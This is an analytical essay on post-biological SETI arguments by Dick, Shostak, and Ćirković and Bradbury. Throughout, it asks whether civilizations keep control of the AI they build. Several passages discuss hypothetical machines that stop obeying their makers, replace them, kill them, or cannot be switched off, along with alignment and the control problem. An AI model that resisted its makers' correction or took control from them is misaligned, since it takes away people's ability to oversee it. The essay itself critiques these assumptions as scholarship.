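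Between discussing Asimov and the Berserkers, Dick says that an AI could have darker purposes "through the programming of its parent biologicals or through its own evolution." This distinction is useful and deserves more than the half sentence he gives it. Bad programming could come from malicious makers or from makers who ask for the wrong thing, which was Wiener's worry. Evolution is a different problem, because even if the makers get an AI's purposes exactly right, those purposes might drift as it rebuilds itself over millions of years. Dick's von Neumann machines, which reproduce better versions of themselves, seem especially prone to such drift.

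Dick could have made more use of his examples in his argument. As he describes it, the Berserkers' directive makes no exception for the people who issued it. Machines that follow it will kill their makers too, if they can find them, so a civilization could disappear because its machines perfectly obeyed a badly chosen order.

Asimov's robots raise the opposite difficulty, because they have not replaced their makers. Dick observes that humans still control them to some extent under the second law, which requires obedience, and that under the zeroth law they can allow no harm to come to humanity. The second law is an attempt at control, while the zeroth is an attempt at alignment and takes precedence in Asimov's fiction, so a robot may disobey people for the good of humanity. Dick offers Asimov's galaxy as a picture of post-biological life without remarking that the makers of its brilliant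 machines are still alive and have some say over them.

Dick says the least about HAL. He writes that it violated Asimov's three laws, but HAL was Clarke's invention, and nobody built it to follow those laws. Dick is therefore saying only that HAL did harm, without explaining why.

Dick uses the stories mostly to illustrate that post-biological beings could turn out good or bad. He draws no conclusion from them about whether the makers survive, because he has already settled that question by then. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* draws more from HAL in its argument about interstellar probes. An altered machine might, like HAL, override its programming and make choices its senders never intended. The story illustrates a specific way control might fail, and because any correction would arrive years late, this risk is a reason to be careful about launching the probe.

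### Whether tool AI would satisfy the Principle

A species might build better and better machines for a million years while the machines remain under its control. Whether this would violate the Intelligence Principle depends on whose intelligence is supposed to improve, and Dick uses the word "intelligence" in two ways.

Dick writes about the knowledge of individuals, groups and societies, and his examples are better education, information and technology, all of which people have and use. In this sense, an obedient AI used as a tool is about the best thing a society could acquire, and it satisfies the Principle completely.

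But Dick says that he mainly means the intelligence of the species, which he ties to the size and structure of the brain. Building an AI doesn't change anyone's brain, so neither tool AI nor a rebellious AI makes the species more intelligent in this sense. That would require altering its members, by genetic engineering or implants, or moving them into better hardware. The Principle therefore gives some support to merger, but none to the idea that a species will be replaced by separate machines it has built.

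Perhaps Dick would say that the intelligence belongs to a whole line of cultural descent that includes both makers and machines, so it doesn't matter which of them has it. That would fit his willingness to call the machines humanity. But then the Principle is satisfied whether the makers control the machines, live as their pets or are extinct, so we can't use it to predict which will happen.

Replacement follows from the Intelligence Principle when it is combined with a claim by MacGowan and Ordway, and Dick presents the two within a page of each other. MacGowan and Ordway held that a society can stay in control only by keeping its automata dull. Under the Principle, no society will keep them dull if it can make them more intelligent. Together, these imply that no society stays in control. The inference is valid, and it is a much better argument than anything Dick himself says about control.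 But it relies on MacGowan and Ordway's claim that highly intelligent automata must dominate, which they didn't argue for.

A weaker claim might be enough, namely that oversight always loses some useful intelligence, because people are slow to check a machine's work and sometimes stop it when they shouldn't. Each relaxation of control would then gain a little more useful intelligence, and a society driven by the Principle would keep relaxing control. How far it would go depends on how much oversight loses and on what else the society wants, and Dick's paper discusses neither.

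Miletić accepts the Principle but describes machines that still work for their makers. In his account, the Principle leads civilizations toward space exploration and the creation of AI, and "possibly even" toward a post-biological existence. Because space is lethal to carbon-based life, they send self-replicating probes. Each probe enters its assigned planetary system and pursues its programmed goals, bearing the cultural hallmarks of its designers as well as an intelligent nature of its own. This account shows that the Principle is compatible with either loyal machines or replacement, but it isn't evidence that tool AI would last, because Miletić assumes the probes' loyalty just as Dick assumes replacement.

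### Later writings, 2006 to 2020

Dick returned to the subject many times, and the biggest change is in who seems to be doing the replacing. In *The Postbiological Universe* (2006), a lecture abstract, he still "adopts" the Principle and admits that cultural evolution is poorly understood. But now the extraterrestrials themselves look for the best way to improve their intelligence, and may long ago have advanced beyond flesh and blood. In his Popular Science article *Could Robot Aliens Exist?* (2008), they have "exchanged organic brains for artificial ones" after reaching the limits of biology, and have "opted for robotic brains". In this version, machines do not usurp their makers. It resembles Kurzweil's account without the brain scanning, and Dick doesn't mention that it differs from the forecasts by MacGowan and Ordway and by Moravec that he had quoted in 2003.

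Dick didn't drop the older picture altogether. Universe Today's *Is Our Universe Ruled by Artificial Intelligence?* summarizes a journal article he published the same year, in which intelligent life makes ever more sophisticated tools until they lead to an AI that surpasses its makers.

His confidence also varies. In the 2003 paper, he concluded that a post-biological universe was a real possibility, "perhaps amounting to probability". In *Don't expect ET to be like us*, Dick (2008) wrote that it "seems inevitable". A few months later, in Popular Science, he put the chances of a robotic race at "greater than 50/50". Neither of the later articles contains a new argument that would explain the difference.

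In the New Scientist piece, Dick lists the objections to his own view. The view assumes that intelligence is the central driver of culture, that strong AI is possible, that cultural evolution makes long-term progress, and that post-biological beings don't go on evolving culturally themselves. He suspects its chief weakness is that it isn't bold enough. The list is fair-minded, but it omits the assumption that the makers lose or give up control of their AI.

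A year later, in a 2009 article that Miletić quotes, Dick widened the definition of a post-biological universe to one in which AI has "either augmented, replaced or substituted" flesh-and-blood intelligence. With "augmented" included, the definition also covers a species that is still alive and in charge but much more intelligent because of its machines. This makes his conclusion far easier to defend, but it no longer implies that anyone has been replaced.

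By 2018 the control problem had become well known, largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and Dick was aware of it. In the introduction to *Astrobiology, Discovery, and Societal Impact*, he mentions new programs in the United States and Europe to study "the problem of runaway artificial intelligence". He cites them as precedents for funding research on the effects of discovering alien life, along with the Human Genome Project, which set aside 3 percent of its $3 billion for ethical, legal and social questions. The index has entries for Bostrom, superintelligence and runaway AI, but none for control or alignment. Asimov's laws appear on the same page as the personhood of AI, in a chapter on ethics. An index is a poor guide to what a book argues, but this one suggests that Dick was at least as interested in the legal and moral standing of machines as in the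 danger to their makers.

In 2020, the year his collected papers came out, Dick gave two interviews that touched on the idea. He told Phillips (2020), in *Steven Dick*, an oral history for the American Institute of Physics, that SETI researchers had mostly ignored it, probably because they couldn't see what to do differently with a radio telescope. In NASA's *The History of the Future, with Steven Dick* (2020), he said that extraterrestrials are "highly likely" to be artificial intelligences, because our brains are limited and AI can do more. That is a good reason for a species to want machines that think better than it does, but it applies equally whether or not the machines keep taking orders.

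## Shostak: machines as engineered successors

Seth Shostak estimates that civilizations take a few hundred years to become post-biological, compared with Dick's estimate of about a thousand. Shostak is a radio astronomer who looks for extraterrestrial signals, and he uses the argument mainly to work out what sort of sender a telescope is likely to find.

### The timescale argument

Shostak presented the argument at a conference in 2009 and published it in *Acta Astronautica* the following year. It goes something like this:

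1. A society becomes detectable when it invents radio.
2. Within a few centuries of inventing radio, it invents thinking machines.
3. The machines improve much faster than living things evolve, and they can repair themselves indefinitely.
4. So the society is biological for only a few centuries of its detectable life.
5. So if we pick up a signal, it probably comes from a machine.

In the conference abstract, Shostak warned that searches of habitable star systems "may be chasing a very short-lived prey".

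The evidence for step 2 is Earth's history. Wall (2016), in *Electronic E.T.*, reports a talk in which Shostak dated radio to about 1900 and the computer to 1945. Shostak expected ordinary computers to match the processing power of a human brain by 2020 or, in the 2010 paper, by 2040. He acknowledged that processing power isn't the same as thought, and that software would have to improve too.

He has given several figures for how long it would then take to get from a machine as capable as one person to a machine as capable as all of humanity. In a chapter of *Cosmos and Culture* (Dick and Lupisella, 2009), he put it at fifty years, which follows from Moore's law, the observation that computing power per dollar doubles about every 18 months. For seven billion people,

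$$\log_2(7\times10^9)\approx 32.7 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 32.7\times1.5\approx 49 \text{ years}.$$

But *ET machines sought by astronomer* (2010) quotes him as saying five years, which would require a doubling about every eight weeks. Moore's law is far too slow for that, so he presumably assumed that the machines would improve faster by redesigning themselves.

Shostak doesn't think the exact dates matter. In the 2016 talk, he said that AI might take until 2100, 2150 or 2250, and he told Abbasi, in *SETI's Seth Shostak on How, When, and Where We Will Meet Aliens*, that 20 years or 200 made no difference. He's right, given the rest of the argument. Suppose each biological society leaves behind machines that transmit for ten million years. A biological phase of 200 years would be about one part in 50,000 of the total, and one of 400 years would be about one part in 25,000, so a signal would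 almost certainly come from a machine in either case.

This reply answers someone who thinks AI will arrive late, but not someone who thinks it will arrive on schedule and then obey its makers for ten million years, because on that view the biological phase never ends. Shostak told Abbasi that he doesn't believe people who say we'll never build such machines, but he doesn't mention people who expect us to build them and keep control of them.

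Shostak (2012), in *Seeking Intelligence Far Beyond Our Own*, also argued that searchers may as well plan for senders much older than us, because SETI will probably fail whatever it does if civilizations last less than a thousand years. This is sensible advice, but he still needs the timescale argument to show that old senders would be post-biological.

### Two kinds of successor

Step 4 requires the biological society to give way to its machines, and Shostak usually makes this move by calling the machines "successors". A successor can be the next thing in a series, as a new phone is the successor to an old one that many people still use. It can also be someone who takes over a position from its previous holder, as an heir takes over a throne. Step 4 requires the second sense, but thinking machines would be our successors in the first sense simply by coming after us.

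In the 2017 editorial, Shostak shifts easily from one sense to the other. He first predicts that people will soon build machines with general intelligence. He then writes that "we are engineering our successors", and in the same sentence refers to "the next intelligent species on Earth", which he expects to far surpass us and design its own superior descendants. He doesn't explain how the machines come to be in charge, or why they would be the "next" species instead of a second one living alongside the first. The word "engineering" makes the omission more noticeable, since engineers normally have some control over what their products do.

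In *When Will We Find the Extraterrestrials?*, a talk at Caltech, Shostak (2009) said the AI community predicts that we will invent our successors and that "the next dominant life form on the planet will be robotic." By August 2010 he was making the prediction himself. Marketplace (2010) quotes him telling BBC News that a society will invent thinking machines within a few hundred years of inventing radio, and will thereby have invented its successors.

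The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?*, an extract from a 2023 book by Jaime Green, contrasts Shostak with Caleb Scharf, then head of astrobiology at Columbia University. Scharf thought machine intelligence might well outlast biology, but that this was only one path life could take. Green observes that Shostak takes the machine future as a given, and adds that it may not be humanity's future, since there might be no room in it for humans.

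### The horse and the Maserati

In the 2016 talk, Shostak predicted that AI would interface with people's bodies for a while and that people would then go fully digital. He compared this to putting a four-cylinder engine in a horse to make it faster. Pretty soon, he said, you decide to "get rid of the horse part and just build a Maserati".

He had been using the comparison for at least fifteen years. In *Interview with Seth Shostak* (Siduri, 2001), Siduri looked forward to having a chip implanted in the brain, and Shostak replied that one might as well drop the horse and have a Ferrari. Siduri objected that "you have to assume that the horse is building the engine". Shostak answered that hybrid technologies never last very long. When the others present offered television as a hybrid of radio and the movies, he conceded that maybe they were right. He didn't return to the question of why humans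 would build machines that made humans unnecessary.

Shostak's horse analogy depends on who decides to replace the horse. When cars replaced real horses, people made that decision and the horses had no say. People had mostly valued horses as transport. In Shostak's version, humans are the horse, but they also install the engine and later decide to remove the horse.

On one reading, the horse is only the body, and the person is the rider, who moves from a slow body to a fast one. This is the merger route, and it fits the 2016 talk, which Wall summarizes in terms of humanity's "machine selves". Someone could reasonably choose this if they would survive the procedure.

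But if the horse is the whole person, it's hard to see why the builder would agree to be replaced. People who could build such machines would more likely build ones that serve them. Perhaps someone else decides, such as an employer who prefers machines or a rival country that has already switched. That would be closer to the Caltech version, in which people put chips in their brains to keep up with machines that are already pulling ahead. Or perhaps the machine decides, but then it has already taken control, and the analogy doesn't explain how.

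The analogy is also awkward for Shostak, because a Maserati is much faster than any person but still goes where its driver steers it, which makes it a pretty good picture of tool AI. Even if he's right that hybrids never last, this only means that people and machines will end up separate, and either could be in control.

### Self-improvement on request

In Shostak's account, machines become so intelligent because people keep telling them to design better ones. "Once you invent a thinking machine", he said in 2016, you tell it to invent something better than itself, "and you build that", then ask the new machine to do the same. In a 2022 interview with The Sun, an American magazine, he again said that the first task we'd give a machine with general intelligence would be to design a smarter one.

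In Shostak's account, each machine obeys its makers and designs a more intelligent replacement, which the makers then build. The makers could therefore stop at any generation by not building the next machine. Yet he concludes that the makers no longer matter. At some point the machines must have stopped obeying, or the makers must have stopped wanting to give orders, and he doesn't say which.

Shostak could reply that obedience only has to fail once if nobody can undo the failure. He doesn't make this argument, but the worry is reasonable. By "better" he seems to mean more intelligent, and a machine could meet a request for a "better" machine with a design that has different aims or ignores instructions. Wiener's problem of giving a machine the right purpose would come up again with every new design, and Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile would have to hold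 for its successors too.

The reply is also complicated by the disobedient machine's own successors. If the tenth machine stops obeying and pursues its own aims, it has the same reason to fear an eleventh that its makers had to fear the tenth, because the eleventh might not share its aims. It should keep building smarter machines only if it has learned how to pass on its aims reliably. If that's possible, the makers might have learned how from the ninth machine, which still obeyed them. A disobedient machine might take the risk anyway if it had rivals, but continued self-improvement isn't obviously a sign that the makers have lost control.

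In *Living Machines*, Shostak leaves the makers out and imagines a machine "intent upon, say, increasing its memory", which builds more circuitry and inserts it. Nobody is giving the machine orders, so the conflict between obedience and takeover doesn't arise. But Shostak starts with a machine that already has its own aims and the freedom to rebuild itself, and an argument for loss of control would have to explain how it acquired them.

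Shostak did once give a reason why people would hand over power. In the 2001 interview, he imagined feeding a very smart machine the Library of Congress and the British Museum, and soon having it run the world or some part of it. He said you would want to do this "because if you don't do it, maybe the next guy does it." This competitive argument is plausible, though only a sentence long. It explains why someone might put a machine in charge of a company or a country, but not why they couldn't later take back control.

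### Goldfish, plugs and wild cards

Shostak has talked about the danger from AI several times, usually briefly and often with a joke. His most direct statement also comes from the 2001 interview, where he responded to the idea that the machines would destroy us by saying that "you don't deliberately kill your goldfish just because you're smarter than they are." He said we might become pets, which he found comforting.

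Shostak is right that greater intelligence doesn't by itself give machines a motive to kill anyone. But people kill enormous numbers of fish that aren't their pets, without any ill will, for food or by draining the water they live in. A pet goldfish is safe because its owner happens to want one. If we became the machines' pets, we would lose all control and depend on them caring about us to make that bearable, and Shostak gives no reason to expect that they would. "You can worry about that if you want", he went on, but he said the real point was that machines could travel to the stars.

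In the Caltech talk, Shostak said that people at AI conferences had moved on from asking whether machines could compose symphonies to asking "whether we'll be able to pull the plug if we need to." He therefore knew about the control problem in 2009, five years before Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He cited the question to show how seriously researchers took thinking machines, but didn't say whether he thought we would be able to shut them down. A little later he returned to the idea of humans as pets, adding that at least we'd get to sleep a lot.

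His chapter on *L*, published the same year, is more serious. He writes that we might threaten our own role on Earth by introducing "a manufactured competitor", and that human dominance would probably end quickly once machines could think, because machines improve so fast. He isn't sure how this would affect *L*. A society run by machines might be less aggressive and so last longer, or it might be less interested in communicating and so be detectable for a shorter time. He says nobody can predict what such successors would do.

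He therefore calls machine intelligence a wild card, along with genetic engineering and contact with other civilizations, and sets all three aside. Leaving them out, he concludes that many civilizations could last a hundred million years, because no single disaster can kill everyone once people have spread to the Moon, Mars and the asteroids.

Shostak deserves credit for saying what he leaves out, but he leaves out a lot. By his own estimates, thinking machines may arrive this century, while spreading out far enough to be safe could take two centuries. Living on Mars would help against a nuclear war or an asteroid, but much less against hostile machines, which he expects to cope with space far better than humans do. *Living Machines* reverses this order, with civilizations spreading out first and then having time to build AI.

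In 2010 Shostak told the BBC that the machines, or at least most of them, "may just pick up and leave", according to Centauri Dreams. He could think of only two things that would interest a machine, matter and energy, because these help with whatever it's doing, and neither is in great supply on Earth. Bostrom and others use much the same premise to argue that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous, since people and their planet are made of matter too. Shostak's version is more optimistic, but it doesn't fit well with calling the machines successors, because their makers may still be on the home planet, using radio, after the machines leave.

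By 2022 Shostak no longer included AI in his list of dangers. The Sun asked him about the Great Filter, which he took to be the idea that technological societies eventually destroy themselves. He replied that viruses, climate change or nuclear war might kill billions of people but not everyone. He didn't mention AI, although earlier in the conversation he had predicted a machine smarter than all humans.

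### Where to point the telescopes

The best defence of Shostak is that he is trying to work out where intelligence in the SETI sense, meaning anything that can build a radio transmitter, is likely to be, not to predict what will happen to humanity. His argument depends on machines outlasting and outnumbering biological beings, whether or not they have also replaced them.

Shostak makes a decent case that thinking machines could be everywhere in the galaxy even if they arose only rarely. In *Living Machines*, he points out that machines travelling at one percent of the speed of light could spread through the galaxy in a few tens of millions of years, a tiny part of its history. In *ET machines sought by astronomer*, he says the first to appear might dominate the galaxy's intelligence in a "winner take all" scenario. Loyal machines could spread just as far, as Tipler's probes were supposed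 to.

Shostak's practical advice is also modest. He would give perhaps a tenth of the observing time to places where machines might be and go on searching habitable planets, which even someone who thought he was probably wrong about machines could accept. Machines need energy and raw materials but not liquid water, so he suggests looking near hot young stars, black holes, neutron stars and the centers of galaxies. He adds Bok globules, which are very cold clouds of dust and gas, because machinery runs more efficiently when it can shed heat into cold surroundings. In 2016 he also proposed looking along the lines between pairs of energy-rich places, in case machines at one were signalling to machines at the other.

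This argument supports adding new places to the search, but not the claim that biological senders are short-lived targets, which requires them to disappear or go quiet. A species with obedient machines might go on transmitting from its home planet for millions of years. Shostak has another reason to expect some quiet, unrelated to AI. In the Caltech talk, he predicted that fibre-optic cables would replace television towers, so Earth would leak less radio into space. But he thought an intelligent species might always want some big radars to watch for comets.

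## Ćirković and Bradbury: efficient computation, whoever governs it

Shostak included cold clouds among the places to search because machinery runs better when it can shed heat. Ćirković and Bradbury had already built a theory around cold. In a paper written in 2005 and published in 2006, they argued that a civilization that cared above all about computing efficiently would go to the outer edge of the Galaxy, where SETI had hardly looked. They call a civilization that has survived its dangerous early period an advanced technological civilization, or ATC, and they use Dick's Intelligence Principle as a guide to what ATCs want. Dick wrote about knowledge and intelligence in general, but they write about bits, which are much easier to count.

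### What a bit costs

Computers turn energy into heat, and physics sets a minimum on how much. Ćirković and Bradbury take the limit from work by the physicists Léon Brillouin and Rolf Landauer:

$$I_{\max} = \frac{\Delta E}{k_B T \ln 2}$$

Here *I*<sub>max</sub> is the largest number of bits that a computer at temperature *T* can process with energy Δ*E*. Boltzmann's constant, *k*<sub>B</sub>, converts temperatures into energies, and ln 2 (about 0.69) comes from the two possible values of a bit. Halving the temperature doubles the number of bits that the same energy buys. For one erg, a ten-millionth of a joule, the formula gives:

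| Temperature | Example | Bits per erg | Relative to 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | A warm room on Earth | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 50 K | A cold shell built far out around a star | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 6 |
| 10 K | The inside of a giant molecular cloud | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 30 |
| 2.7 K | The cosmic microwave background | 3.8 × 10¹⁵ | 110 |

A refrigerator doesn't help, because the energy it uses counts toward the computer's total. The computer needs surroundings that are already cold, so the argument about computing leads to a claim about where in the Galaxy to live.

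The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle do better. Ćirković and Bradbury also allow that quantum computers might not be bound by it. But they need only the weaker claim that cold is a lasting advantage, which seems reasonable.

### Toward the rim

At the Byurakan conference in 1971, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that advanced computers would dump their heat into the microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Ćirković and Bradbury agree with the idea but think he assumed too low a temperature, because starlight warms everything in the Galaxy slightly above the background's 2.7 K. Starlight weakens with distance from the centre. Far enough out, one can treat the Galaxy as a single point of light, so the radiation reaching a body falls with the square of its distance *R*. The body gives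 off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature *T*, so *T* falls as 1/√*R* and the number of bits it can process per erg rises as √*R*. Doubling the distance therefore allows about 41 percent more computing for the same energy, until the microwave background becomes the main source of warmth.

The rim is also less exposed to supernovae and similar explosions, which heat computers as well as endangering planets. They matter very little beyond about 15 kiloparsecs from the centre. (A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years, and the Sun is roughly 8 kiloparsecs out.) Ćirković and Bradbury count the rim's relative scarcity of heavy elements as another advantage, because it means that stars have burned less of the hydrogen there. Stars convert only about one percent of their mass into energy, and most of that energy left the Galaxy long before any ATC could use it, so an ATC would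 rather fuse the hydrogen itself. Molecular clouds are also cold inside, but they form stars and break up within about a million years, which is probably too soon for a civilization that plans on longer timescales. ATCs stay in the Galaxy because they would run out of matter outside it.

Ćirković and Bradbury offer this migration hypothesis as a solution to Fermi's paradox. In it, ATCs live in a ring around the edge of the Galaxy, far from the nearby stars that most radio searches target. They don't waste energy on broadcasts, and would gain little from talking to minds trillions of times less capable than their own. If they did look our way, the light reaching them would have left the Solar System before it had a civilization.

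Ćirković and Bradbury predicted that conventional radio searches would find nothing, and urged astronomers to look for waste heat and large structures, including at the edges of other spiral galaxies. In *Slysh Haloes*, Garrett (2026) also proposes looking for waste heat from cold computers, with a three-tier search at submillimetre wavelengths and six tests for telling an engineered radiator from a naturally cold object.

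### The most controversial assumption

Ćirković and Bradbury list eight assumptions. Several are ordinary scientific caution, such as that the laws of physics hold everywhere and that there is nothing special about the Earth. Three of them bear on who controls the computers:

- Habitable planets form only in part of the Galaxy, but ATCs can live outside it (their fifth assumption).
- Interstellar travel is possible but will always be slow and expensive for anything larger than nanomachines (the sixth).
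- ATCs tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, whatever their biology, culture or history (the eighth).

Ćirković and Bradbury call the eighth the "most controversial", and defend it by considering what a civilization might become in the very long run. It could devote itself to pleasure, like their picture of imperial Rome, or to the greatest achievements it can manage, like the Greeks at Olympia. Either way, they argue, it would want as much computing as possible.

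This leaves out a civilization that wants most of all to remain in charge of its own affairs. It would also want plenty of computing, but would turn some down if getting it meant building a machine it could no longer correct. Earlier in the paper, Ćirković and Bradbury make the milder assumption that efficient computing is one of an ATC's important desires, "if not the most important". If it's only one of several, the machines' makers can give up some efficiency for supervision, and whether they do depends on how much they would have to give up.

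### "Being computers" or "having computers"

Ćirković and Bradbury explicitly set aside the question of control. They write that it "is not of key importance for our analysis" whether ATCs are best described as "being computers" or "having computers". If ATCs are computers, the machines are the civilization, but if ATCs have computers, someone else owns the machines and may still be able to switch them off.

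The best defence of ignoring who governs the computation is that the energy limit is the same either way. A living species with a warehouse full of processors must use the same minimum energy per bit as a mind that consists of processors. The limit also applies whatever the bits are for, so when one computer checks another's work, the checking counts as information processing just as much as the work does. An ATC could therefore supervise its machines heavily and still satisfy the eighth assumption, as long as the supervisors are cold and efficient computers.

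The palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach divided the history of life into six long stages, or megatrajectories, running from the origin of life to the appearance of intelligence and technology. Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that post-biological evolution might be a seventh. It would begin with AI at least equal to evolved intelligence, together with a few other powerful technologies such as building things molecule by molecule. They don't think it has to involve even a partial abandonment of biological material, though they call that "certainly one of the options". Evolution would become intentional instead of Darwinian, but they don't say whether the intentions would belong to the machines or to their makers.

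The defence holds up so far, because we can calculate how many bits a computer can process at 10 K, or look for its heat, without knowing who owns it. But the paper also predicts who will move and where, and it is less clear that ownership can be ignored there. Ćirković and Bradbury first say that ATCs will move "their computing facilities" to colder regions, which sounds like the behaviour of an owner. They then say that if post-biological evolution predominates, "the entire ATC" will tend to migrate. They don't describe what the owners do if they are still biological.

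### Waiting 23,000 years for a message

Suppose the makers stay at the Sun's distance from the centre and put their computers 7 kiloparsecs farther out, at the 15-kiloparsec mark where supernovae hardly matter. Ćirković and Bradbury don't do this calculation, but it takes one line:

$$7 \times 3{,}260 \approx 23{,}000 \text{ light-years}$$

A message between the makers and their computers takes 23,000 years to arrive, so a correction would reach the computers 46,000 years after they reported a fault. That delay is about 460 times as long as for Tipler's probes at fifty light-years. Here too, the makers would have to rely on what they had built in before launch.

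The delay also makes the computers much less useful to their makers, who would wait 46,000 years for the answer to a question. That might be tolerable for a mathematical proof, but not for running a hospital. A civilization that consists of computers avoids this problem because the minds that want the answers are next to the processors. The journey therefore makes sense mainly for ATCs that are computers, rather than ATCs that merely have them. Whether the migration happens thus depends on a distinction that Ćirković and Bradbury set aside.

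Ćirković and Bradbury discuss delay as a reason for ATCs to stay compact. In a footnote, they argue that once an ATC is complex enough, it becomes very hard to separate an intelligent part of it from the rest by any distance at which the speed of light matters. They think this might rule out all but the simplest interstellar drones. They expect ATCs to be compact "in both biological and postbiological cases". They would presumably answer the 23,000-year delay by saying that living makers travel with their machines.

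The makers could go too, but the trip would be much harder for them. A post-biological civilization can travel slowly as stored information, with backup copies and very little energy. At one percent of the speed of light the journey takes 2.3 million years, and a stored mind can spend all of it switched off. A living population would need a working habitat for roughly 90,000 generations, and under the sixth assumption, moving anything that large is slow and takes a lot of resources in every era. Ćirković and Bradbury mention stellar engines, hypothetical devices for moving a star, so perhaps the makers could bring their sun and planets along, though they would need a very strong reason to do it.

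### How much the rim is worth

It isn't clear that they have one. The paper gives the energy density of starlight near the Sun as 7 × 10⁻¹³ ergs per cubic centimetre, and that of the microwave background as 4 × 10⁻¹³. From these one can estimate the temperature *T* of a large black object floating in our part of the Galaxy, well away from any star. If *U* is the total energy density and *a* is the radiation constant, then

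$$T = \left(\frac{U}{a}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{1.1\times10^{-12}}{7.57\times10^{-15}}\right)^{1/4} \approx 3.5 \text{ K}.$$

Moving the object to a place with no starlight at all would lower its temperature only from 3.5 K to 2.7 K and let it process at most about 27 percent more bits per erg. Nearly all of the 110-fold improvement comes from moving away from the home star, and one light-year is far enough for a star like the Sun.

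The makers could therefore keep their computers a light-year from home and wait one year for a message. They would do about a fifth less computing than at the rim. But the loss may be much smaller, because a working computer also has to get rid of its own heat. If that heat alone keeps it at about 10 K, the difference in starlight changes its temperature by only about a fifth of one percent.

Ćirković and Bradbury say that the efficiency limit rises "considerably" beyond 10 kiloparsecs, and that the savings soon make up for the journey. That may be right for a mind with no competing concerns, since even a gain of 27 percent adds up over billions of years. Safety from supernovae is another reason to go. But makers who want to keep control can have most of the benefit without leaving, so they have much less reason to move to the rim. A year's delay is also a problem for supervision, as Wiener's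 example of the ruined factory owner illustrates, but people could at least work on it.

Ćirković and Bradbury hold rival explanations of the silence to a strict standard. They reject the idea that civilizations always destroy themselves, since it would require a hundred civilizations to each have a separate fatal war. A good explanation has to cover practically every civilization, and they think migration does, because the same physics and desire for efficiency apply to every ATC. But makers who stay home to supervise their machines would be exceptions, and they would be living among the stars that SETI searches. Ćirković and Bradbury could reply that an efficient civilization leaks little energy wherever it lives. That's a reasonable reply, but it relies on efficiency rather than distance, and living makers who heat their houses and use radar may not be very efficient.

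### Survivors by definition

Ćirković and Bradbury describe ATCs as the societies that survive the threat of self-destruction "through warfare or accident", and suggest in a footnote that one might define an ATC as a community immune to every kind of natural catastrophe. If building a misaligned AI is one of the accidents that can end a civilization, ATCs have by definition already avoided it. Ćirković and Bradbury therefore need to assume only that some civilization avoids it, and don't have to explain how.

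It's legitimate to begin with the survivors, since nobody will detect a civilization that no longer exists. But an AI that killed its makers would leave a technological civilization behind, just as it would in Dick's way of counting *L*, and that civilization would be an ATC by any test in the paper. The definition excludes only failures that leave nothing running, so a civilization can end up as an ATC whether its makers solved the alignment problem or died because they didn't.

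Ćirković and Bradbury suggest that an ATC can't easily prove its own design is the best possible, so it might leave younger civilizations alone in the hope that one of them finds something better by "dumb luck". This would give a powerful machine a selfish reason to spare less intelligent beings, but it would give the machine's makers only modest protection. The machine would know its makers' ideas better than anyone else's, because it began as one of those ideas, and it might expect more novelty from other civilizations.

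### Ćirković on AI risk

Ćirković knew people who worried about AI. In their 2006 paper, he and Bradbury thank Bostrom for technical help. Ćirković became a research associate of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and the two of them edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The book includes a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the dangers of AI, among them what is now called the alignment problem. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to work on that problem full-time.

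It doesn't appear in his own SETI paper of that year, *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008), which contrasts two kinds of advanced technological civilization. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star without limit, while the "city-state" stays compact and improves what it has, partly because delays and noise make a large civilization inefficient. Ćirković argues that the city-state is more likely, because empires grow out of biological drives, such as filling every niche and leaving many children, which lose their point once a civilization is post-biological. He again doesn't choose a route to post-biological life, saying it's "not important for the present purposes" whether uploads, robots or something else is correct.

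But how a civilization becomes post-biological matters to this argument, because it affects which drives the successors start with. An accurate upload of a person who wants children will also want children, at least until someone edits it. A robot's drives come from its makers or its training, and might include a desire to expand. Uploads are the successors most likely to keep the old drives, and Ćirković's main example is a society of uploaded minds from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*.

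He also proposes measuring a civilization's success by how far an agent can shape its surroundings to suit its wishes. By this measure, makers who lose control of their machines have failed and the machines have succeeded, so it matters a great deal who the agent is, but he doesn't raise the question.

Ćirković assesses the remaining dangers using Bostrom's classification of existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or permanent collapse. He says an ATC is immune to most of them, but not to slow biological decline or internal disasters such as civil strife or totalitarianism. He thinks totalitarianism is the most persistent of these, and argues that an empire is easier to subvert than a compact civilization because it keeps large armies that a tyrant could turn on its own citizens. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks included badly programmed superintelligence. Ćirković leaves it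 out, which treats it as a danger ATCs no longer face. He also doesn't mention that in a compact civilization of uploads, anyone who controls the computer controls every citizen's body and surroundings, and so wouldn't need an army to become a tyrant.

In *Dysonian Approach to SETI* (2011), Bradbury and Ćirković joined the futurist George Dvorsky in arguing for searches that look for large engineering projects instead of messages. A typical target is a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Their programme includes the study of "artificially super-intelligent evolutionary trajectories", according to Centauri Dreams' *Rethinking SETI's Targets* (2012), but control is not among its four strategies. There is good reason to leave it out, because a shell could outlast its builders (Centauri Dreams, *Eternal Monuments Among the Stars*, 2012), and astronomers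 can therefore find one without knowing who was in charge or whether anyone is left.

Bradbury and colleagues do think that the inhabitants affect a shell's temperature. Dyson imagined a shell at about 300 K, which is comfortable for living things, but they consider that temperature wasteful from a post-biological point of view. They suggest looking for shells at around 50 K, where each unit of energy can process six times as many bits. To give off all the Sun's energy at 50 K, a shell would need a radius about 62 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, compared with about 1.7 times at 300 K. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected on these grounds that hotter shells would probably be better, because they shed much more heat from each square metre.

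Astronomers who found a shell at 50 K couldn't conclude that its makers were gone. Living beings could keep warm homes near the star and put their computers in the cold outer layers, and the outside would still radiate heat at 50 K.

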